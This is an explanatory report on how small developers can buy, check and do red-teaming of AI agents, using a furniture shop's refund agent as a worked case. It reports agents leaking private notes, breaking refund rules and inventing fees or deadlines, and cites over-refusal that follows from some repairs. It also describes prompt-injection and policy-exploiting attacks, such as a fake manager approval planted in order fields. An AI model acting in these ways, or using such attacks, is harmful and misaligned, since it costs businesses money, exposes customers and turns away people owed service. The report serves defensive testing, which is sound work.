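*Security theatre* is a measure that makes people feel safer without doing much to protect them. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues argued that much of the public talk about red-teaming comes close to this. They surveyed 104 research papers and examined six exercises that companies or news outlets had described: tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON.

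All six exercises found harmful or risky behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The companies described fixes but often left out the details, so outsiders struggled to tell whether the fixes were good enough. Only three of the six published specific examples of what had gone wrong. Crowd workers, who typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, tended to stick to harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. A tester on a fixed fee could easily do the same.

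Feffer and colleagues found another imbalance in the 104 papers they surveyed. Of these, 69 dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with risks that nearly everyone agrees are unacceptable, such as leaking private data. A small developer that buys a test based on this research may get a report that covers offensive language at length and leaked addresses only briefly, although a leak would probably do the developer more damage.

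The finding that nobody cancelled a release is weaker than it sounds, because Feffer and colleagues looked for cases in public reports and news stories, and a company has little reason to publicise the testing of a model it has shelved. Fixing a problem before release is also a good result. In all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues thought red-teaming was useful as one test among several, but objected to treating it as an answer to every worry about a model's safety.

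They also saw that changing the tester can't solve the problem of who will block a release. An internal team may never recommend it, because its employer wants to release the product. An outside team may be more willing to recommend it but usually has no power to block the release. In a start-up, the founder has that power but may also need the bank's money.

Later work has mostly tried to improve red-teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* accepts that the practice helps but calls it a small part of the tools developers need. It criticises current practice for concentrating on technical flaws in models, and treats red-teaming as thinking critically about whether a proposed solution suits its purpose. By that standard, the start-up's testers should be free to ask why the agent needs to cancel bookings at all. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish confirmed failures from success rates, which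 suggests that a developer that buys a test to find failures is less open to the charge of theatre than one that buys a score.

### Why an outside test can still be worth buying

Outsiders sometimes find what a capable internal team has missed. Government testers at CAISI combined ordinary software vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems with an attack that hijacks an agent. The combined attack got past several AI-based protections and worked about half the time. OpenAI reports that it fixed the problem within one business day. OpenAI employs many security specialists, so a start-up with none should expect outsiders to find more. The case is evidence of outsiders' skill, but CAISI doesn't depend on OpenAI for its income, so it is weak evidence about testers whom the developer pays.

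Specialists can also reuse what they learn. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) describes how the testing firm AIDX Tech applied ten attack methods to a Malaysian company's customer-service chatbot. A year later, AIDX applied ten methods, at least six of them the same, to a tool that tells job seekers on the website JobStreet how well they match a vacancy. According to *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* (2026), AIDX spent 40 workdays on the second project and JobStreet's parent company spent four. A small developer could hardly have built the same skills in four days.

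Reuse has limits, however. AIDX spent 10 of its 40 days learning about the product and its inputs and another 15 building the test data. According to the case study, generic testing methods aren't enough on their own for an unusual product. A cheap test that skips those 25 days of work will probably consist mostly of reusable parts.

The most practical argument for buying a test is that many small developers would otherwise do no testing. Staufer and colleagues found that even the makers of prominent agents rarely publish safety evaluations. At a start-up with four engineers and a launch date, a purchased scan may be the only adversarial test of the agent before customers use it. Someone can accept everything critics say about incentives and still think a weak test is better than none.

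Whether this is true depends on how people use the result. Let p be the share of products that have a serious flaw and d the chance that a test finds it. Among products with a clean report, the share that still have a flaw is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose half of all booking agents have a serious flaw. If a shallow test finds 20% of these flaws, 44% of the agents with a clean report still have one. If a thorough test finds 80%, that falls to 17%. The shallow test helps the developers whose flaws it finds, provided they fix them, but it should hardly change the bank's opinion of an agent that passed. A bank that treats the clean report as permission to connect the agent to customers' accounts could be worse off than if it had no report and stayed cautious.

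### What Singapore's pilot found

Singapore has come closest to a field study of outsourced testing for ordinary AI products. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and its parent agency paired 17 organisations that had built or used AI applications with 16 testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers a hospital's report summariser, a bank's email writer and a volunteer-run fact-checker, among others. The pilot's rules required an outside tester and a test of the whole application. They excluded checks of whether a company had followed its procedures, which are the most obvious kind of paperwork exercise.

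The organisers also chose not to ask for the test results, so the main report doesn't count the flaws that testers found or missed, or that developers fixed. They wanted to learn how companies choose and design tests, and companies might have been less willing to take part if a government agency had seen their failures. But without the results, the pilot can't show whether bought testing made the products safer.

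It gives a better picture of the work involved. Many of the pairs spent a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few spent hundreds. Choosing what to test took so long that they had little time left to run the tests, and most used only a few hundred test cases. Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. These buyers did far more than fill in a form, but they had volunteered for a public project about good testing, so they were probably more interested in it than a start-up that needs a report quickly. Only seven of the 17 projects used adversarial red-teaming, and most concentrated on ordinary accuracy and reliability.

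A client can have a lot of influence over its own test. Fourtitude, the Malaysian company that AIDX tested, makes a chatbot for public agencies and utilities, and worried that a model trained abroad might offend racial, religious or cultural sensitivities in Malaysia. It wrote 68 prompts about these subjects, and AIDX applied its ten attack methods to each, for a total of 680 test cases. The whole process took about three weeks, but the first test run took one day.

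The client's prompts made the test much more relevant, since AIDX had difficulty finding out which subjects would cause offence in Malaysia. They also meant that the tester mainly looked where the client already expected trouble. The pilot did not test accuracy, which Fourtitude had listed as another priority. A developer that wants to learn something would probably do best to supply its own prompts and reserve part of the tester's time for anything the tester finds suspicious.

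The AI Verify Foundation published only a disguised version of the results. AIDX found that an attack success rate was hard to interpret by itself, so it ran the same cases on the underlying model and compared the results. It also planned to delete the test data and results when the project ended. This protects the client's secrets, but a client that hasn't kept its own copy can't repeat the test after the next update.

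The Paris firm PRISM Eval sent Changi Airport's chatbot about 27,000 adversarial prompts on six subjects, including illegal activities and hate. The plan was to measure the chatbot, improve it, and measure it again. This is the right way to find out whether a purchased test leads to a safer product, but the published case study contains no figures from either measurement. According to the case study, there is also no accepted threshold for how robust a public chatbot should be, so the airport judged the results by its own expectations. A developer that mainly wants to pass could set its own threshold after seeing its score.

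CheckMate, the volunteer-run fact-checker, was probably the participant most like a small developer. The AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025) reports that CheckMate's tester, the British firm Advai, found ready-made benchmarks a poor guide to the system's overall robustness. Advai could improve its attacks because it knew how CheckMate's agent passed work from one step to the next. A customer who bought only a benchmark score would not have learned about those attacks or known why to distrust the score.

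Singapore made the pilot a permanent programme in July 2025, and it was still running in 2026, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The technology arm of Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank, entered a chatbot that only answers employees' questions about their insurance and benefits. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that the team expected routine validation. The testers used adversarial prompts in several languages and scripts, which a team with that expectation is unlikely to try by itself.

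Testing firms publish success stories too, but these are weaker evidence. Mindgard, for example, describes a large regulated company that used its platform and found "real, exploitable vulnerabilities". Mindgard doesn't name the client, and its summary of benefits includes neither the number of vulnerabilities nor any retest results. One benefit it does list is evidence that the company can use to defend its AI security, which a company treating safety as a checkbox would also want.

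These cases show that paid testers can do careful work on real products, but none measured whether a small developer's product caused fewer problems after testing. A better-measured experiment comes from another industry.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who sent the report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what would happen if the regulator changed this arrangement.

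The old system had strict rules. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. One team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also ban auditors who cheated. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost around 40,000. At the price factories paid, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

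The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random 20% of the measurement sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and took the same readings again. The auditors knew the odds but not which visits the engineers would check.
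4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at some of the factories in the old system, so the researchers could compare the honesty of the two groups. There, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The reform cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

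Some auditors worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the reform probably did not work just by attracting more honest people. Six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the reformed group than in the other group, and the dirtiest factories had made the largest cuts.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every factory in the reformed group got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence, from outside the random comparison, that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. They also warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries.

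### How far the parallel holds for AI testing

The same basic conflict of interest arises when a start-up picks and pays the firm whose report goes to a bank. Gujarat also gives reason not to rely on certificates for testers, since its auditors were certified and many still gave false readings.

But an AI tester is harder to check than a pollution auditor. Two laboratories that measure the same chemical in the same waste water should get similar numbers, while two red teams may honestly find different flaws in the same agent. If the second team finds a flaw that the first one missed, the first may have been lazy or just unlucky. Shallow testing may also be a bigger problem than false reporting. A scanning firm can send attacks that were never likely to work and report every reply accurately.

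The penalties differ too. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, and it kept the harshest penalties for the worst polluters, which probably explains why those factories improved most. A small AI developer usually risks only losing a sale. If the customer never reads past the first page of the test report, honest testing will have much less effect. On the other hand, the factories had to buy audits, whereas many AI developers choose to test, and some want to know the result.

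A single developer can't assign itself a tester at random or set up a central fund. A large customer, such as a bank, could do something similar by choosing the tester itself and adding the fee to the price of the contract. The bank would then be the tester's client, and the developer would have no way to reward a lenient report. An insurer could do the same for the companies it covers.

At the $1,500 daily rate used in the earlier hypothetical project, a $1,000 "manual test by experts" buys about five hours of one person's time, including writing the report. A buyer who accepts such a quote should assume that software will do nearly all the work.

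The start-up could also check the tester's work. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the client secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. The start-up could plant three known flaws of varying difficulty in its test copy, such as a tool that skips a permission check. A tester with a 20% chance of finding each flaw will miss all three about half the time (0.8³), while one with an 80% chance will miss all three less than 1% of the time (0.2³). If the tester reports none of the planted flaws, the start-up has a strong reason to doubt its work. Finding all three would be weaker evidence that the tester is good, because real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

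The start-up can state in the contract that the copy may contain planted flaws. In Gujarat, part of the auditors' incentive came from knowing that somebody might repeat their measurements. The start-up must keep the planted flaws out of the product that customers use.

### Do formal assurance levels suit small firms?

As a different safeguard, Brundage and colleagues propose stating how much confidence an audit can support. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies whose general-purpose AI is at most a year behind the best. Higher levels give auditors more time and access.

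| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system from outside, with some internal information | Flaws that need sophisticated attacks; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the system's inner workings, internal documents and staff | Problems in parts they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
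| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, decisions and relevant staff | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware and tamper-evident records as well, with surprise inspections | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

When Brundage and his co-authors wrote in January 2026, only AAL-1 was ready for use, and the two highest levels still needed research. The costs are rough estimates. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems or arrange insurance for them, so they would benefit from more demand for audits. The table nevertheless shows clearly what a cheaper audit leaves out.

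The levels themselves don't suit a small developer. Even AAL-1 costs 20 to 40 times as much as the hypothetical $15,000 project. Much of the work at the higher levels addresses problems the start-up doesn't have, such as secret training runs. The start-up also can't give auditors access to the inner workings of a model that another company hosts.

In one respect, though, a small firm is easier to audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that AAL-1 reveals little about a company as a whole, because a big developer has many other models and internal systems. They make an exception for a company that does almost nothing except develop the one audited system, which describes the start-up well. A good test of its only agent covers most of the harm its AI could do.

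Two of the mistakes that Brundage and colleagues describe are common enough to matter for developers of any size. One is *configuration drift*, in which a change to the system prompt, filters or tools makes an accurate report out of date. They want a certificate to state which version it covers and which changes would invalidate it. The report from a $149 scan can do this too, for example by stating that it applies to version 2.3 of the booking agent and lapses if the start-up adds a tool or replaces the model.

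The other mistake is to test parts only separately, when they may be safe on their own but dangerous together. For example, a model may refuse harmful requests in a chat, and a booking system may work as its programmer intended, but the agent that joins them may still cancel the wrong booking.

A customer should also ask whether the tester saw the real product. JobStreet's parent company ran AIDX's test cases itself, in a copy of its live system, and sent AIDX the outputs in files. This was a sensible way to protect the platform, and nothing suggests that the company altered any results. But a dishonest developer could remove embarrassing replies or test a safer version. At AAL-2, auditors check that the system they examined is the one in use. A small tester can run a simpler check by sending a few harmless prompts to the live product and comparing its answers with the copy's.

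### Signs of a serious test

Feffer and colleagues end with a list of questions to answer before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. The researchers ask what the testers will attack, how much risk is acceptable, who will see the report and who is responsible for the fixes. A buyer can check a quote or report for answers to many of these questions.

| What to look at | Serious test | Shallow test |
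|---|---|---|
| Target | The current product with its tools, data and filters | The bare model, or a copy without the risky tools |
| Goals | Failures that would hurt this business and its customers | The seller's standard list |
| Attacks | Testers change them after seeing the replies | Fixed prompts, sent once |
| Judging | People read a sample of both passes and failures | Automatic scores that nobody checked |
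| Findings | Exact inputs, logs and the number of tries | Grades, colours and totals |
| Limits | A list of what the testers left out | A claim to be comprehensive |
| Follow-up | A retest with new versions of each attack | A certificate |
| Validity | Changes that make the report out of date | No version number or end date |

These signs follow from how tests fail, but none of the studies discussed here checked whether tests with them make small developers' products safer. A good report can also lack some of them for a good reason. For instance, the testers might leave exact attack text out of the version for customers, as long as they give that text to the developer.

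A developer can look for some of the signs before it pays by asking for a sample report and reading one finding closely. An engineer should be able to repeat the attack from the description alone. Trail of Bits promises a runnable demonstration for each finding, test programs that the customer keeps, and a retest of the fixes. It says that other firms supply the demonstrations only sometimes, but that claim comes from an advertisement. The list is still useful for questioning other sellers.

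The number of findings is a poor guide to how thorough the testing was. A tester can fill a report with trivial problems, while a week of careful testing on a well-built agent may find only one or two serious ones. If the report lists no problems, the developer should ask to see the attacks that failed. Fifty different attempts to cancel someone else's booking, some clearly written in response to the agent's earlier replies, are evidence of a real effort. A long list of abusive questions unrelated to bookings suggests that the tester just ran its standard scan.

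The developer should also ask whether the tester counted errors as successful defences, as Noumi and colleagues found that PyRIT did. A crash or time-out can block a harmful request by accident, according to the JobStreet case study.

A bank reading the start-up's report can look for the same signs without knowing anything about AI. It can check that the version number matches the agent it is buying, that the scope includes cancellations, and that somebody retested each serious finding after the fix. If the bank asked for these details on its form instead of a yes or no, the start-up would have a reason to pay for the second quote.

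## What must a developer without safety staff still do itself?

Software and hired testers can do most of the attacking, but someone at the developer has to decide what the product must never do, which findings matter and how to fix them. Suppose the furniture shop has ten employees, none of whom work on safety, and replaces its chatbot with an agent that answers questions, looks up orders and can issue refunds. The agent runs on an open-weight model that the shop fine-tuned on its old customer emails. The owner has set aside $6,000 for a year of testing.

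### A list of unacceptable outcomes

The shop should begin with a list of outcomes it can't accept, which takes no knowledge of AI. The owner, the employee who handles refunds and the programmer who connected the agent to the order system could write it in an afternoon. They go through each tool the agent can use and each kind of data it can read, and ask what the worst result would be. Last year's complaints will suggest a few more. The list might be:

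1. The agent refunds an order that nobody placed.
2. It sends a refund to someone other than the buyer, or to a card the buyer didn't use.
3. It refunds more than the customer paid, or refunds the same order twice.
4. It refunds an order after the 30-day limit without a person's approval.
5. It promises a refund or discount that the shop doesn't offer.
6. It refuses a refund that the shop owes, or invents a fee or deadline.
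7. It reveals another customer's details or the staff's private notes.
8. It tells a customer that a wardrobe is safe without its wall bracket.

The last three are easy to overlook because they can happen without an attacker. The scoring guide in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) counts both failures in item 6 as false claims, however politely the agent phrases them. In a conversation from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a refund agent reasoned that it shouldn't reveal the internal flags on a customer's profile, then told the customer about staff concerns about past refunds.

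No generic probe can test for item 1. "I've refunded order 4471" is a costly mistake unless that order exists and qualifies for a refund, and garak's detectors can't access the shop's order database to check. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, found the same problem at a simulated refund desk, where the reply was the same whether or not the required eligibility check had been done before the refund. The shop therefore has to write each item so that someone can check it against the shop's records. For item 1, the test is whether the payments log contains a refund for an order number that isn't in the database.

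Generic jailbreaks are also a poor way to attack a firm's own rules. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) tried to make an airline's customer-service agent break its policy in 20 scenarios, for example by cancelling a ticket that didn't qualify. Against GPT-4o, a well-known jailbreak succeeded 35% of the time, while a simulated customer who used no special tactics succeeded 42.5% of the time. An attacker that read the policy, then planned a false story and what to leave out, succeeded 70% of the time. Without the step that picked out the relevant rules, its success rate fell to 55%. A current model may resist much better than GPT-4o, which is old, but the shop should still give its attacker the refund policy.

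### What to tell the testers

The shop then writes a one-page scope. It records the version of the agent, describes a test copy with the same tools and made-up customers, and lists three kinds of attacker: a stranger with no order, a customer with a real one, and anyone who can write text the agent will read, for example in an order's note field. Chen and colleagues planted a fake manager's approval in fields like this, and a customer-service agent gave out store credit above the $100 limit in its guidelines. Claude Opus 4.6 kept to the limit in the same test.

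The wording of red-teaming instructions also affects what testers find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and identified 13 ways in which the instructions differ. They then rewrote each of five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same attacker model used each version to write 100 attacks against each of five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

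Changing the kind of harm in the instructions typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Instructions with formal definitions of harm had a lower success rate (15.1%, against 18.7% without them). Naming a specific act instead of a general category of harm had mixed effects. Success fell from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm but rose from 20.7% to 22.7% for psychological harm.

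The results for examples and definitions are less certain because both came with the original instructions, and other differences between the five sets could explain the results. The study also used models as attackers, and none of the harms resembled a false refund. But it supports a more general warning from Feffer and colleagues that a test can't rule out harms it didn't cover.

The shop can apply these findings with little effort by giving the attacker a short example of each outcome and saving the exact definitions for the judge. It should also run the attacker at least once with a much broader goal, such as costing the shop money in any way it can, because otherwise the test will cover only the outcomes that three employees thought of. It should keep the instructions with the results, since success rates from different instructions aren't comparable.

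### Checking and sorting the findings

If the attacker makes 2,000 attempts, the shop doesn't need a model to judge items 1 to 4, because a short program can compare the refunds in the test copy with its orders. At Mohammadi's refund desk, rules of this kind caught every refund that skipped the eligibility check and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. A model that read only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all of these faults but only 9 of 50 invented promises.

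A person should therefore check the judge's verdicts on items 5 to 8. If the judge reports 60 successes, reading them all takes about an hour. The developer should also read a random 100 of the 1,940 attempts that the judge marked as failures. If none of the 100 is a missed success, the upper end of the 95% interval is still 3.6%, or about 70 missed successes among the 1,940. Reading 300 and finding none would lower that to about 24, but would take five hours instead of less than two.

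The shop then groups the successes that exploit the same weakness and estimates what each weakness would cost in a month:

expected cost = times the situation arises × failure rate × cost of each failure.

With made-up figures, the result might look like this:

| Finding | Times a month | Failure rate | Cost of each failure | Expected monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds an order that nobody placed | 10 | 5% | $600 | $300 |
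| Refuses a refund that the shop owes | 200 | 2% | $150, paid by the customer | $600 |
| Insults a customer after long provocation | 5 | 20% | $20 | $20 |

The shop should fix the false refunds and the wall bracket first, and leave the insults for later. Wrongly refused refunds, which involve no attacker, currently have a higher expected cost than false refunds. But the ten monthly attempts at a false refund will increase once somebody finds a trick that works and posts it online. At 200 attempts a month, the expected cost is $6,000, the shop's whole testing budget. The wall bracket is equally urgent because a falling wardrobe can kill a child, and the shop shouldn't try to put a price on that.

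### What prompt changes, filters and further training cost

The easiest fix is to add a rule to the system prompt, which takes a few minutes and often helps. In *SkillSecurer* (2026), added instructions cut unsafe runs from 13 of 30 to 3. In one of those three, the model ignored a new rule to warn the user first. In the other two, the models never reached the section that contained the new rule. Nakash and colleagues had some success repeating the relevant rules before every reply, but an attacker with four tries at each request still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

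Many filters are free, but they can block honest customers. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran 15 prompt-injection filters on harmless records from simulated retail and airline support. Some flagged none of the records, and one flagged 93%. ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 80% of the tasks. Benchmark scores were a poor guide to choosing a filter. With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in one benchmark and 2% in another. The best filter, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82% of attacks on one agent benchmark and 100% on another with almost no false alarms, though all the attacks were static.

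Liu recommends measuring false alarms on the agent's own data. Before installing a filter, the shop could run it over a thousand of its order records. But these filters look for planted instructions, so they would probably do little against a customer who lies about an order.

A large general-purpose model can also act as a filter, with a similar trade-off. In *SkillHarm* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4% to 12% of successful attacks but blocked at least 40% of the runs without a successful attack. Sonnet 5 missed 36% to 44% of successful attacks and blocked 14% to 26% of the other runs.

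The shop has its model's weights, so it could also train the model on the attacks it has found. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this on a model with 4 billion parameters, using static attacks and others that an attacker model had generated. The average success rate of static attacks that the model hadn't trained on fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one kind rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and an adaptive search still succeeded 40% of the time. The model also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 49.5% instead of 61.9%.

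Better training can lower attack success rates much further. He et al. got the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10% by training with more varied attacks and rewarding the model for checking that each action followed from the user's request. *LocalAlign* (2026) also reports success rates below 10% in most settings, with little loss of usefulness. A developer with only one programmer is more likely to end up with something like the simple version.

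*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains one way such training leads to wrong refusals. The harmful requests used in training also contain harmless wording, and the model learns to refuse other requests with that wording. If the shop trains its agent on messages from fraudsters who say that a parcel never arrived, the agent may start refusing customers whose parcels really didn't arrive.

### Why blocking the reported inputs leaves the weakness

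If the shop's agent issued a refund during a test because it believed whatever the customer told it about an order, blocking the exact messages that worked probably won't stop a different story from working. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu hid in simulated shop records. In that new setting, PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 56% of those containing attacks it hadn't.

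Ordinary software has a similar problem. In *P2Patch* (2026), a repair that blocked the original attack could still be bypassed in two runs out of five.

A fix that stops every attack in a test may also make a filter flag harmless content. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) retrained a filter on web pages with deceptive pop-ups, and the success rate of those attacks fell from about 90% to zero. But the filter's false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 39% for one type of agent and 77% for another, apparently because it had learned to flag pop-ups in general.

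Blocking is still useful as a temporary step. The system in *PI-Hunter* (2026) blocks each injection it finds so that the next search has to try other routes. The shop can likewise block the story that worked, run the attacker again, and see what else gets a refund. If three unrelated stories all work, the problem is that the agent can issue refunds without verifying what the customer says.

### Limits on the refund tool

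The shop can fix that in ordinary code between the agent and the payment system. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. One of their examples is a furniture retailer's chatbot, where the main risk comes from customers' own messages.

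The shop's agent would send the refund program only an order number and an amount. Before paying, the program checks that:

- the order exists and belongs to the customer who is logged in
- the delivery was within the last 30 days
- the shop hasn't already refunded it
- the amount is no more than the customer paid
- the money will go back to the original card

Any refund above $200 waits for a person, as does every refund once the day's total reaches $1,000.

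An attacker may still convince the model that an imaginary order exists, but when the model requests the refund, the program finds no such order and no money moves. The attacker's wording makes no difference because the program doesn't read the conversation. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) compares the two kinds of repair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in its system prompt about where refunds could go. When a program checked the same rule before each refund, the agent refused to send the money elsewhere and passed the case to a person.

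Some fraud will get through, because a customer with a real order can falsely claim that the sofa arrived broken. The daily limit means the shop can lose only about $1,000 a day before a person gets involved, however many people try this.

These checks might take a programmer two days to write, and they slow some refunds down. If 40 refunds a month exceed $200 and each takes five minutes to approve, the approvals take more than three hours a month. The shop shouldn't set the threshold much lower just to be safe, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. They also describe a stricter design in which the model can only match the customer's message to a list of approved requests. This design resists attacks better, but it turns away honest customers whose requests aren't on the list.

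Limits on the refund tool don't stop the agent from promising a refund, inventing a fee or giving dangerous advice. For item 8, the shop can have the program send an approved safety text whenever a customer asks about wall brackets. It can do the same for its refund terms, though this makes conversations stiffer. Leaks are easier to prevent, because an agent without access to the staff's notes can't reveal them.

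### Retesting after every change

The shop should keep a file with every confirmed attack, several rewordings of each, and 200 real customer requests with the names removed. It should run the whole file whenever it changes the model, the training data, the system prompt, a tool or a filter.

The test includes genuine requests because most repairs make an agent refuse more often. If the agent wrongly refused 4 of the 200 genuine requests before a repair and 16 afterwards, it is now turning away another 6% of genuine customers. Before seeing the result, the shop should decide how many wrongful refusals it can accept.

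Changing the model can invalidate earlier test results. With the same attacker and airline policy, Nakash and colleagues succeeded 54% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 and 80% against Qwen2.5 70B. Given a simple rule to verify customers before acting on their accounts, GPT-4o failed to follow it 2.5% of the time and Qwen 32%. Fine-tuning the same model again also calls for a full retest, since Cao and colleagues found large differences between runs that differed only in their random seed.

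The file contains only static attacks, so the shop should also rerun the adaptive attacker after adopting a new model or making a major change to the prompt. The file is enough for a change to the opening hours. The refund program needs its own tests, but these take seconds because they don't involve a model.

### Flaw reports from customers

Customers will find failures that the tests missed, and the shop needs to hear about them. A link beside the chat window could open a short form that goes to a named employee.

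FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues introduced in June 2026, is a good model for the form. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. If the person answers yes to the third, the system stops the normal process and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Only six fields are required, though a detailed report can have up to 30. The person can download the finished report or send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once.

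The shop can copy the first two questions. If a customer reports that the agent has already caused harm by issuing a false refund, the shop should switch off the refund tool that day and let the agent keep answering questions. It should also ask whether the customer has published the flaw, because publication makes the repair more urgent.

AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the person reporting a problem accessed it. A furniture shop's customer won't know the model or version, so the shop should record the versions of its model and system prompt with every conversation. The report form can then ask for only the time, the order number and what went wrong.

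If the flaw seems to come from the original open-weight model, the shop can use FLARE-AI to report it to that model's developer. Longpre and colleagues warn that small developers may find it harder to connect their systems to these machine-readable reports. A shop with ten employees can manage with an inbox that somebody reads every day, as long as each confirmed report also goes into the retest file.

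### Dividing the $6,000

No study has compared ways of dividing a budget this small, so the following split is a judgement based on what each kind of testing can find.

| Use | Amount | Share | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | $300 | 5% | Six garak scans at about $50 each |
| Adaptive attacker | $900 | 15% | Four rounds of three separate runs |
| Expert | $4,500 | 75% | Three days at $1,500 |
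| Reserve | $300 | 5% | Extra tests after a reported flaw |

Scanning gets a small share because it is cheap and doesn't cover any of the eight outcomes. It is still worth doing because the shop fine-tuned its model, and a scan may show that the model now complies with harmful requests it used to refuse. More scans of the same version would add little.

The adaptive attacker tests the shop's own list. At the prices used earlier, 20 goals with 100 tries each cost about $15, or $75 with models five times as expensive. At the higher price, a round of three runs costs $225, and four rounds a year cost $900. The shop could save money by running an open attacker on its own hardware. Feffer and colleagues used one that fits on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card, but their attacks succeeded more often when a frontier model wrote them.

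The expert gets the most money because a person can notice outcomes missing from the list and look for flaws in the order system and refund program. The shop should use two of the expert's days before launch, after it has added the refund limits and dealt with the attacker's findings, so that it doesn't pay $1,500 a day for what software could have found overnight. It can save the third day for the first time it changes models or for a serious report from a customer.

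The budget excludes the time employees spend writing the list, reading transcripts and making repairs, which could easily total two weeks over the year. With only $1,000, the shop should keep the scans and three of the four attacker rounds ($975 in all), skip the expert, and have a person approve every refund.
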